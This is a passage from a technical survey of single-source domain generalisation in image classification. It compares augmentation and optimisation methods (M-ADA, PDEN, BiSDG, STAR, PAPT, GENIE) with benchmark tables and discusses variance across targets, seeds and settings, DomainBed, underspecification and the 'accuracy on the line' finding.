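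The penalty keeps the artificial images close to the source, which limits how much variety they add. Qiao and colleagues therefore added a term to the objective in their method, M-ADA. They trained an autoencoder V, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, on the source images. V reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so rewarding the reconstruction error β‖x⁺ − V(x⁺)‖² pushes the artificial image x⁺ away from the source in pixel space, while the original penalty keeps it close in embedding space. The extra term raised the measured distance between the source and artificial domains from 0.032 to 0.078.

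M-ADA also changes how the model learns from the K artificial domains S₁⁺ to S_K⁺. Volpi and colleagues combined several models trained with different distance penalties. M-ADA trains a single model by *meta-learning*, which rewards updates on one dataset that also help on others. Each round takes a trial step on the source and then measures the loss of the resulting parameters on the artificial domains:

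$$\hat\theta = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; S), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \Big[\ell(\theta; S) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(\hat\theta; S_k^+)\Big]$$

The step size is η. The second update favours parameters from which learning on the source also reduces the loss on the altered copies.

The standard test trains on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and uses four other digit collections as targets. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, MNIST-M puts MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds, SYN contains computer-generated digits, and USPS contains handwritten digits from US mail. The table gives accuracies compiled in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, including results for later methods.

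| Target | ERM | Volpi and colleagues | M-ADA | RandAugment | PDEN | AdvST | BiSDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 27.8% | 35.5% | 42.6% | 54.8% | 62.2% | 67.5% | 70.1% |
| MNIST-M | 52.7% | 60.4% | 67.9% | 74.0% | 82.2% | 79.8% | 85.2% |
| SYN | 39.7% | 45.3% | 49.0% | 59.6% | 69.4% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| USPS | 76.9% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 77.3% | 85.3% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| Average | 49.3% | 54.6% | 59.5% | 66.4% | 74.8% | 80.1% | 82.7% |

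M-ADA beat ERM by nearly 15 points on SVHN but by less than 2 on USPS, which already resembles MNIST. Most of its lead over the earlier adversarial method came from the autoencoder term, since average accuracy fell to 55.4% without it. On average across these targets, RandAugment did better than both adversarial methods. It picks at random from a list of standard edits written by people, such as rotations and contrast changes, while the adversarial methods search for the model's weak points.

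A few real target images can help more than either. In a separate experiment, Qiao and colleagues trained M-ADA on all the MNIST training images and got 36.6% accuracy on SVHN. Fine-tuning on 70 labelled SVHN images, seven per digit, raised accuracy to 56.3%.

### Keeping the labels correct

An altered image is useful only if its label is still correct, and larger alterations are more likely to make it wrong. M-ADA's formal objective places an infinite penalty on any change of label, but the program cannot check the label of an image it has just made. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source*, an extended account of the method, Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021) state that they assume the label stays correct if the steps are small enough.

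The penalty on distance in embedding space offers some protection, but only for features that the model already uses. If a taxi classifier ignores roof signs, an alteration can erase the sign while hardly moving the embedding. Removing the penalty made little difference on the digits, where average accuracy was still 58.7%. M-ADA did best with three artificial domains, and accuracy kept falling as Qiao and colleagues added more, which they attribute to instability from too many adversarial examples.

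Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive Domain Expansion Network for Single Domain Generalization*, address the problem with a learned generator. Their method, PDEN, trains a network G that turns an image x and some random noise n into an altered image G(x, n). Training balances two requirements:

- *Safety*: the classifier must still assign the altered image to the right class, and a second generator must be able to turn it back into the original.
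- *Effectiveness*: the generator tries to make altered images whose representations are far from those of the originals, while the classifier learns to bring each pair together. Another term rewards the generator for producing different images from different noise.

After training each generator, PDEN adds its images to the training set, retrains the classifier and starts a new generator. Accuracy on the digits rose quickly with the first few artificial domains and then levelled off. Li and colleagues used 20 domains. They argue that this levelling off makes PDEN's images safer to add than M-ADA's, which hurt performance when there were more than three domains.

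PDEN's safety test still relies on the classifier's own predictions. A model that identifies taxis by yellow paint will pass an image in which the paint remains but the roof sign has disappeared. The reverse generator makes this less likely, because the image must keep enough detail to rebuild the original, but it doesn't separate the details that determine the label from the rest.

### Random filters, styles and pseudo-domains

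Other methods use alterations that people expect to leave the label unchanged. *Random convolutions* filter an image with random weights, replacing each pixel with a weighted sum of nearby pixels. This scrambles colour and fine texture but preserves most outlines. *Style transfer* repaints a photograph in the style of another picture while keeping the photograph's layout. Both methods rely on the assumption that shape determines the label, which is reasonable for distinguishing giraffes from guitars but not ripe bananas from green ones.

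Enomoto goes further and treats each kind of alteration as a separate domain. Every training image then appears in several "pseudo-domains" with known environment labels, so algorithms designed for several sources can run on one. Enomoto tested pseudo-domains made with IPMix and with three styles modelled on PACS (painting, cartoon and a sketch-like style produced by an edge detector). When the target was one of the PACS styles, Enomoto left the corresponding alteration out of training. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50 networks. SD (spectral decoupling) is a training method that penalises very large outputs.

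| Training | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, original images only | 60.6% | 56.3% | 53.4% | 32.2% |
| Random convolutions | 62.1% | 62.8% | 53.2% | 34.7% |
| IPMix | 64.6% | 65.9% | 55.6% | 34.9% |
| ERM, original and two IPMix domains | 64.6% | 63.4% | 55.1% | 36.6% |
| ERM, the same and three styles | 64.9% | 69.9% | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| SD, original and two IPMix domains | 65.6% | 64.1% | 56.7% | 37.1% |
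| SD, the same and three styles | 61.4% | 69.7% | 55.6% | 30.5% |

Adding the three styles raised accuracy on PACS by about 6 points with both ERM and SD. On TerraIncognita, where the domains are camera locations rather than artistic styles, it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points with ERM and 6.6 with SD, leaving both less accurate than ERM on unaltered images. Enomoto concludes that testing on PACS alone could favour techniques that work only for changes of style.

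The multi-source algorithms contributed less to accuracy than the alterations did. SD with two IPMix domains averaged 55.9% over the four benchmarks, against 55.2% for ordinary training with IPMix and 50.6% for ERM on the original images. One multi-source algorithm, MLDG, lowered accuracy on VLCS with every alteration tested. This may be because pseudo-domains, unlike real domains, contain the same pictures with the same labels, so they can vary how an animal looks but not what appears alongside it.

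Enomoto also compared artificial with real variety using the same number of original images. One model trained on n images from a single source plus their altered copies, and the other trained on n/3 images from each of three real domains. The three-domain model improved steadily as n grew. The single-source model's accuracy depended heavily on which source it used and did not improve consistently with more data, although it beat the three-domain model for some sources.

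### Bi-level optimisation and descriptions of the target

The method in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, BiSDG, responds to what its authors call a lottery: models do well on targets that happen to resemble the altered training data and badly on the rest. BiSDG creates five surrogate domains, each from a fixed combination of three edits. One shifts colours and contrast, for example, and another rotates, moves and slants the image. A small network, the prompt encoder, then looks for what the images in a batch have in common and outputs a scale γ and a shift β for each of the classifier's features:

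$$\tilde z = \gamma \odot \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and spread of the features in the batch, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Training is *bi-level*, with one optimisation inside another. The inner optimisation fits the classifier to the original source images while holding the encoder fixed. The outer optimisation adjusts the encoder so that the resulting classifier has a low loss on the surrogate domains. Because γ and β come from a batch, the model presumably adapts at test time to a batch of unlabelled target images.

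Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization*, use a text description of the target domain, noting that people who cannot collect target images can often describe them, for instance as night-time driving in snow. Their method, STAR, converts the description into a vector φ with CLIP's text encoder. It shifts each batch of source features so that their average is φ, finds the directions in which the shifted features vary most, and keeps only the part of the original features that lies in those directions. A further term pulls the features towards CLIP's own embeddings of the source images. In the experiments, the description was only the name of the target domain, such as "Art Painting".

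The next table compares both methods with some of their baselines, all using a ResNet-18 network trained on PACS photographs. MixUp trains on blends of two images, L2D learns to generate new styles, and AdvST uses adversarial training to set the strength of standard image edits.

| Method | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 52.8% | 17.0% | 23.2% | 31.0% |
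| Volpi and colleagues | 58.0% | 25.3% | 30.1% | 37.8% |
| L2D | 67.6% | 42.6% | 47.1% | 52.5% |
| AdvST | 69.2% | 55.3% | 67.7% | 64.1% |
| BiSDG | 70.5% | 55.9% | 69.5% | 65.3% |
| STAR | 75.3% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 60.3% |

STAR had the best result on paintings but was 16 points behind BiSDG on sketches. Heidari and Guo present STAR as the best method on PACS, but their comparison leaves out AdvST, which has a higher average. BiSDG's lead over AdvST is small, and its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.9 points, about as large as the gains.

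The order reverses on DomainNet, where both methods trained on real photographs. STAR scored higher than BiSDG on all five targets: 45.9% against 43.1% on paintings, 17.1% against 15.9% on infographics, 45.7% against 43.5% on clip art, 35.2% against 31.9% on sketches and 9.2% against 7.1% on quick drawings. BiSDG's average of 28.3% is only 4.3 points above MixUp's, compared with a gap of 34 points on PACS. Large gains on PACS, which has seven classes of object, are therefore a poor guide to gains on DomainNet, which has 345.

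Neither BiSDG's results nor STAR's isolate the new idea very well. BiSDG's two ablations remove the adversarial part of the inner loss and the standardisation of features, but not the prompt encoder or the bi-level training. Without the adversarial part, average accuracy on digits drops from 82.7% to 79.2%, slightly below AdvST. STAR's average on PACS falls from 60.3% to 55.8% without the term that copies CLIP's image embeddings, so part of its gain comes from CLIP and not from the description. Running STAR with a deliberately wrong description would show how much the words contribute.

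Some of these scores may also be too high because of how researchers chose the settings. BiSDG uses five surrogate domains with three edits each, the values that gave the best accuracy on SYN, one of the test domains. Li and colleagues likewise show the effect of PDEN's settings by plotting its accuracy on the target domains. Someone with a single source and no target data could not tune a method this way.

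### Where the gains vanish or reverse

If an alteration helps mainly on shifts it resembles, results should differ sharply between targets even when the average improves. CIFAR-10-C is convenient for testing this because each of its 19 targets applies one known corruption to the same set of small photographs. The table shows the accuracy Li and colleagues reported at the highest severity for five corruptions, and the average over all 19.

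| Corruption | ERM | RandAugment | M-ADA | PDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 65.9% | 86.0% | 69.4% | 69.6% |
| Zoom blur | 60.0% | 88.6% | 68.0% | 83.7% |
| Defocus blur | 53.7% | 89.3% | 61.2% | 82.2% |
| Shot noise | 35.4% | 56.0% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| Pixelation | 41.1% | 37.4% | 52.3% | 70.8% |
| All 19 | 56.2% | 74.9% | 65.6% | 77.5% |

RandAugment raised accuracy by 36 points on defocus blur but lowered it by 4 on pixelation. Its standard edits include changes to contrast and sharpness, which somewhat resemble fog and blur, but none breaks an image into blocks as pixelation does. PDEN's learned alterations worked much better than RandAugment's against noise and pixelation, but worse against fog and both kinds of blur. The method of Volpi and colleagues raised average accuracy by 2 points but lowered it on impulse noise from 25.7% to 22.3%.

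Similar reversals occur with driving scenes. Qiao and colleagues trained networks to label the parts of computer-generated street scenes, with a foggy motorway as the source and two towns, each in five conditions, as the targets. The score is the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions. M-ADA raised the average from 27.2 to 29.0, but in the New York-like city it lowered the score from 34.8 to 32.0 in fog and from 12.4 to 9.7 at night. PDEN avoided both falls and averaged 33.8.

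A method that generates no new images can also help on one target but not on others. d-SNE pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. In the digits experiments, d-SNE trained on MNIST reached 93.2% on USPS, far above M-ADA's 78.5%, but did slightly worse than ERM on SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN. Tighter classes seem to help when the target looks like the source, but not when the backgrounds are unfamiliar.

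These comparisons support the claim that augmentation works by making training images resemble the target domain, though resemblance is easier to judge once the results are known. For example, it is not obvious in advance that cartoon and painting styles would hurt performance on camera-trap pictures rather than merely fail to help. Vuong and colleagues' theorem guarantees success only for alterations that preserve the invariant features, so applying it requires knowing which features are invariant.

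### Pretrained generators and backbones

Recolouring or filtering an image uses only the image and a rule. But a text-to-image generator is trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures in many styles, so using one brings data from other domains into the training set, even without new photographs.

*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually clear evidence of this. Its method, PAPT, keeps the image generator's weights fixed and learns numerical vectors that replace words in the generator's prompt. A *category prompt*, fitted to the source images, replaces the class name in "a photo of a ...". A *domain prompt* fills the gap in "in the style of ...". PAPT trains each new domain prompt to produce a style unlike those already in a memory bank, while a second loss term keeps the image recognisable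 as its class. The bank starts with three styles that people chose, including watercolour and oil painting.

The table shows PAPT's accuracy on PACS as the researchers added its parts one by one. Each column is for a different source domain, and each figure is the average accuracy on the other three, which could hide a poor result on any one of them.

| Training images | Source: photographs | Source: paintings | Source: cartoons | Source: sketches |
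|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 34.0% | 58.6% | 66.4% | 27.5% |
| With generated photographs | 40.2% | 59.2% | 68.8% | 66.9% |
| With category prompts and named styles | 55.6% | 68.9% | 71.6% | 69.4% |
| Full PAPT | 62.1% | 69.8% | 78.6% | 80.3% |
| Earlier prompt-driven method | 60.1% | 78.8% | 82.7% | 62.9% |

When the source was sketches, prompting the generator with phrases like "a photo of a dog" raised accuracy by 39 points, about three quarters of PAPT's total gain. Photographs were one of the three targets, so the generator had supplied a domain that the experiment treats as unseen. When the source was photographs, the same step added only 6 of the 28 points. The larger gain came with category prompts and named styles, including oil painting and watercolour, which are close to one of the targets. PAPT's higher overall average, 72.7% against 71.1% for the earlier method, also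 depends on its result with sketches as the source, and it does worse than that method when the source is paintings or cartoons.

Enomoto also replaced the ResNet-50 *backbone*, the pretrained network that a method fine-tunes, with a vision transformer. Plain ERM then averaged 59.3% over the four benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for the best augmented ResNet-50 model. The new backbone added 17 points on PACS but nothing on TerraIncognita. The gain could come from the architecture, the pretraining or both.

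The effect is largest with multimodal language models, which take images and text as input. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization*, fine-tuned such models to classify images and explain the classifications. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a description, some reasoning and a conclusion for each training image without access to the label. The researchers trained a smaller model, from the open InternVL3 family, on these explanations and plain labels together. This model then wrote its own explanations, and the researchers used the ones that reached the right label in three further rounds of training.

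When trained on a single OfficeHome domain, the 2-billion-parameter InternVL3 averaged 89.8% on the other domains with art as the source, 92.5% with clip art, 86.4% with product pictures and 88.7% with real-world photographs. The overall average was 89.4%, compared with 62.0% for PAPT with a ResNet-50. Most of that difference probably comes from pretraining, since GPT-4o scored 90.1% on OfficeHome and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 scored 85.1% without fine-tuning on the dataset. The untuned 2-billion-parameter model scored 3.4%, but only because it often failed to follow the instructions, so its starting point is hard to judge.

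Xu, Wang and colleagues measured how much the explanations helped when training on three OfficeHome domains. The 2-billion-parameter model reached 89.2% with labels alone and 88.6% with GPT-4o's explanations alone. The full method, which combines the two, reached 91.1%, about 2 points more than labels alone.

Using a pretrained model's knowledge is fine for someone who needs a working classifier, but a high score then no longer measures what a method can learn from one source. That knowledge also helps less where pretraining did not cover the target well. On TerraIncognita's camera-trap pictures, the untuned 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 scored 46.8%. Fine-tuning it on labelled pictures from three other camera locations raised the score to 66.7%, and the full method reached 70.7%.

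## Measuring how much performance varies across datasets

A classifier's accuracy outside its source domain can change with the target domain, the source domain, the random seed, or the settings its designers chose. The seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the examples. The table gives one example of each. The first two are from the results by Enomoto and *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* described earlier. The third is from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), and the fourth is from *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*.

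| What changes | Example | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One ImageNet model on five ImageNet variants | 4.3% to 65.6% |
| Source | ERM on PACS, trained on photographs or on cartoons | 42.2% to 76.5% |
| Seed | 100 runs of a language model on one kind of sentence pair | 0% to 66.2% |
| Settings | OfficeHome, after 5,000 or 15,000 training steps | 51.3% to 63.9% |

Error bars usually cover only some of this variation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz criticise papers that vary the random seed but ignore the randomness in the hyperparameter search. They repeated their whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, so their standard errors include both sources of variation. But all three repeats used the same target domains, so these standard errors don't measure how the results would change on other targets.

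### Splitting a source-by-target table

Suppose researchers train one model on each of several sources and test every model on every target. The accuracy of run r with source i and target j can be written as

$$y_{ijr} = m + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

Here m is the overall average, a_i is the effect of the source, b_j is the effect of the target, and e_ijr is seed noise. The *interaction* c_ij is the effect specific to that pairing of source and target. The 3-by-3 table below uses invented numbers, and none of its targets is also a source.

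| Invented accuracies | Target X | Target Y | Target Z | Source average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 79% | 57% | 53% | 63% |
| Source B | 64% | 66% | 50% | 60% |
| Source C | 67% | 57% | 47% | 57% |
| Target average | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

The source effects are +3, 0 and −3 points, and the target effects are +10, 0 and −10. Without interaction, source A would score 60 + 3 + 10 = 73% on target X. It scores 79%, so the interaction for that cell is +6. The interaction is −6 for A on Y, −6 for B on X, +6 for B on Y, and zero elsewhere.

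Squaring each effect and adding over the nine cells gives 600 for targets, 54 for sources and 144 for interactions, out of a total of 798. Targets account for 75% of the variation, sources for 7% and interactions for 18%. Source A is the best choice for an unknown target that resembles these three, but B is 9 points better when the target is known to be Y.

With one run per cell, seed noise can't be separated from interaction. If accuracy varied between reruns of the same cell with a standard deviation of 5 points, noise alone would add about 100 to the interaction total on average (4 degrees of freedom times 25), so a value of 144 would be weak evidence of real interaction. Averaging several runs per cell reduces the noise but not the interaction, much as collecting more data from one hospital doesn't reduce the between-domain variance.

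In many tables the sources and targets are the same datasets, so the diagonal contains ordinary tests on the source. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) uses this layout for reward models, which score the answers of other AI systems. Its models take images and text, and some had learned shortcuts from the text alone that worked well on the diagonal and badly elsewhere. Including the diagonal in the analysis mixes the advantage of testing on the source with differences between shifts, so it is better to report the diagonal separately. Each source's average then covers a different set of targets, but fitting the source and target effects jointly to the remaining cells corrects for this if the interactions are small.

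### Averages, worst cases and quantiles

Dwork, Hu and Shao point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that an average error of 0.25 could come from a classifier that makes no errors on three quarters of domains and is always wrong on the rest. The table compares this classifier (B) with two other invented ones, all tested on 100 domains. A has an error of 0.25 on every domain. C has an error of 0.05 on 99 domains and an error of 1 on the last.

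| Summary of the error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 90th percentile | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Worst case | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of domains with error above 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 1% |

The mean is the same for A and B, and the worst case is the same for B and C. The median makes B look best. The standard deviation separates all three, but it doesn't measure quality, because a classifier that is wrong half the time in every domain has a standard deviation of zero. In real results, it may also mainly reflect how much the targets differ in difficulty, which is the same for every method.

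The last row is the measure that Dwork, Hu and Shao use in their theory. It is closely related to the quantiles that Eastwood and colleagues minimise, because at most 10% of domains have an error above 0.3 exactly when the 90th percentile of error is at most 0.3. This measure is often the most useful summary for decisions about deployment, provided someone can say what error is tolerable.

Estimating how much performance varies across domains takes many targets. If a classifier fails on a quarter of all domains, three randomly chosen targets will include no failure 42% of the time (0.75³). A 95% chance of including at least one failure requires 11 targets, or 59 if the classifier fails on only 5% of domains. A single-source test on PACS has three targets, and they are not a random sample. The worst result also tends to get worse as researchers add targets, so worst cases from benchmarks with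 different numbers of targets are not comparable.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that the usual metric varies by field. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy for datasets with rare subgroups, while domain-generalisation benchmarks focus on the average.

### Rankings that reverse between benchmarks

*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* compares optimisers, the rules that turn the gradient of the loss into changes in a model's parameters. SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam rescales these steps using running averages of past gradients, and SAM searches for parameters around which the loss stays low. The paper's own optimiser, GENIE, rescales the updates to stop a few parameters from dominating. For each result below, the researchers trained a model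 on one domain, measured its accuracy on the other domains, and averaged over all choices of training domain.

| Optimiser | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 49.5% | 60.4% | 45.9% | 22.8% | 44.7% |
| Adam | 64.3% | 56.2% | 50.7% | 33.5% | 51.2% |
| SAM | 57.7% | 66.7% | 59.2% | 26.8% | 52.6% |
| GENIE | 69.5% | 69.9% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 58.5% |

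SAM beats Adam by an average of 1.4 points across the four benchmarks. It is 10.5 points ahead on VLCS and 8.5 ahead on OfficeHome, but 6.6 behind on PACS and 6.7 behind on TerraIncognita. Leaving out either VLCS or OfficeHome would put Adam ahead on average. The four differences have a standard deviation of 9.4 points. If the benchmarks were a random sample of tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be 4.7 points, over three times the average difference. Running more seeds would not reduce this uncertainty much, because most of it comes from having only four benchmarks.

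SAM's overall lead of 1.4 points over Adam comes almost entirely from one source. When the source is Caltech101, one of the four VLCS collections, SAM scores 54.4% and Adam 33.7%, which contributes 1.3 points of that lead. Within PACS, SAM does worse than Adam overall but better when the source is cartoons (75.6% against 72.1%). Each of these scores is an average over three targets, so the results for individual targets could include further reversals.

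These results therefore support only the claim that SAM did better than Adam on VLCS and OfficeHome with these settings, not that SAM is better in general. The evidence for GENIE over Adam is stronger, because GENIE does better on all four benchmarks and so has the higher average however they are weighted. GENIE still does worse than Adam when trained on two of the 16 sources, photographs and one camera location, and worse than SAM on OfficeHome.

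Small differences in the table are also hard to interpret because the detailed results give error bars only for the GENIE models, and these reach ±5.2 points when the source is sketches. The CORAL results provide an unintended check on the noise. CORAL penalises differences between the training domains' features, so with one training domain it has nothing to penalise and should be the same as ordinary training. With Adam and SGD, the two methods' scores are identical. With GENIE, which adds random noise to its updates, CORAL scores 56.4% on OfficeHome and ordinary training scores 58.6%. If the two procedures were the same, a gap of about 2 points can arise by chance or from differences in settings.

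The ranking of SAM and Adam on PACS also depends on who ran the experiment. In the standard test with three training domains, the paper lists SAM at 85.3% and Adam at 84.2%, using figures from an earlier study. In the paper's own runs of 5,000 steps, SAM gets 82.4% and Adam 84.2%.

Yu, Liu and colleagues observe that no algorithm has brought large improvements across all kinds of shift. They recommend finding out where each model works and fails. For someone choosing an optimiser, the most relevant row or column is the one closest to the intended use, even if it is less precise than the overall average.

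### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested whether a decade of specialised algorithms had improved on empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Their software, DomainBed, ran nine algorithms on seven datasets with three ways of choosing settings. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain. With three repeats, they trained 45,900 networks.

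*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* concluded that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art. ERM beat the best published averages on Rotated MNIST (98.0% against 97.2%), PACS (85.7% against 84.5%), VLCS (77.4% against 75.9%) and OfficeHome (67.5% against 65.5%). These comparisons favour ERM somewhat, because DomainBed used a ResNet-50 on the natural images while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. The comparison among the nine algorithms is fairer, since all used the same networks and hyperparameter search. ERM's advantage was also uneven. On the LabelMe photographs in VLCS, it scored 63.3%, below the earlier method's 67.6%.

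Later results weaken the conclusion but don't overturn it. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* reports results for 13 other algorithms on four benchmarks, all trained on several sources. Five have a higher average accuracy than ERM's 68.9%, by at most 1.3 points, and training with GENIE reaches 72.6%. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, however, no algorithm beat ERM on both diversity shift and correlation shift.

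ERM's accuracy also depends on how it is trained. All four rows in the single-source table above use the standard classification loss with no penalty for differences between domains, yet their average accuracies range from 44.7% to 58.5%. An algorithm can therefore appear to improve on ERM only because its designers compared it with a badly tuned version. SGD's low score may be partly due to short training. With several source domains, its accuracy on OfficeHome rose from 51.3% after 5,000 steps to 62.5% after 10,000, while SAM's barely changed.

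### Models that differ only in the seed

McCoy, Min and Linzen isolated the effect of the random seed by fine-tuning the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence in each pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

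All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI pairs. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, all the runs were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526.

The target was HANS, a dataset built to catch models that use shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This shortcut often works on MNLI, but it fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Across all the pairs designed to defeat this shortcut, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. It was fairly consistent on the other five main categories of HANS, so the seed mattered much more for some targets than others.

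Researchers who compared two methods by training each once could easily have mistaken chance variation between training runs for a difference between the methods. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit MNLI equally well, and that little in the training favours one over another.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. The runs that handled word order relatively well and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. This fits the idea that the runs reached different solutions rather than stopping at different points on the way to the same one.

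*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and measured how much the seed affected accuracy on the source domain itself. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but most of that came from the limited size of the test set. The estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was only 0.21 points. Choosing seeds by source accuracy barely helped, because the best 15% on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For the larger model, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 2.08 points.

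D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out source data but behave differently once deployed. They found examples in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, prediction from health records and genomics.

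Underspecification differs slightly from the problem in the digit example, where the source data favour one classifier, though possibly the wrong one. With underspecification, the source data favour neither classifier, so which one training produces depends on chance. A more accurate source test cannot help in either case. Retraining with several seeds and comparing the models on altered data can reveal underspecification, but this is less useful in the digit example, where every seed may lead to the same mistake.

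### Whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy

These results seem to conflict with one of the best-known findings about distribution shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the source against its accuracy on a target. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line.

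The line appears when both axes use the *probit* scale, which converts an accuracy into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2. The table gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line explains.

| Source and target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, and a new set of similar photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 |
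| ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, and the same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, and later images of the same regions | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, and cameras at new locations (pretrained models) | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same wildlife cameras (models trained from scratch) | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing the settings, the length of training or the number of source examples only moved models along the line. Target accuracy usually remained below source accuracy, but the gap was predictable. The "effective robustness" used to assess CLIP measures how far a model lies above such a line.

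Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes have normally distributed inputs in d dimensions, with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. In the target, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. A linear classifier with weights θ then satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{T}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{S}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

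where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. The first term is a straight line. The second measures how far the shift happens to point along the direction the classifier uses. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term nearly vanishes. With α/γ = 0.7, for example, source accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% correspond to target accuracies of about 82%, 88% and 95%.

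The model also suggests that accuracies should depart from the line when the shift affects a feature that some classifiers use more than others, because the last term then matters. In Colored MNIST, the shift is entirely in colour, and the classifiers that rely on colour have the highest source accuracy and the lowest target accuracy. Pretraining data can also contain information about the shift, which may raise a classifier's target accuracy above the line.

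A second condition concerns the covariance of the input features. The line should hold if this covariance changes only by a constant factor. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. The R² was 0.44 with noise that was independent from pixel to pixel, and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the pictures.

Their clearest exception is Camelyon17, in which models detect tumours in tissue images and are tested on a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the source data ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably.

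Label errors can reverse the usual positive relation between source and target accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on a version of Colored MNIST with some wrong labels and tested them on clean digits with a weaker link between colour and label. When the models fitted the wrong labels, those with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The positive relation returned when the training labels were clean or when training stopped before the models had fitted the errors.

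Source accuracy can also mislead when researchers compare datasets rather than models. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), strengthening the link between colour and label in the training data raised training accuracy towards 99%, but lowered accuracy to 14% when the link was reversed. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% in both cases. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) found a milder effect with pictures of trucks and buses. Raising the share of white trucks from 75% to 90% increased accuracy on trucks by 4.2%, but reduced the detection score for trucks on unbiased pictures by 21%. A high score can therefore be a sign of an easy shortcut in the data. This does not contradict Miller and colleagues, who compared models trained on the same source.

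A strong overall trend is also compatible with McCoy and colleagues' results, because the trend lines cover models with widely different source accuracies, whereas the 100 BERT models were within 1.2 points of each other. Knowing that a model with 95% source accuracy usually beats one with 70% on the target doesn't help much in choosing between two models at 84%. Checking whether a linear trend exists requires labelled target data, so someone with only one source has to use the likely type of shift to judge whether to trust the trend.

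### Choosing a model with one source

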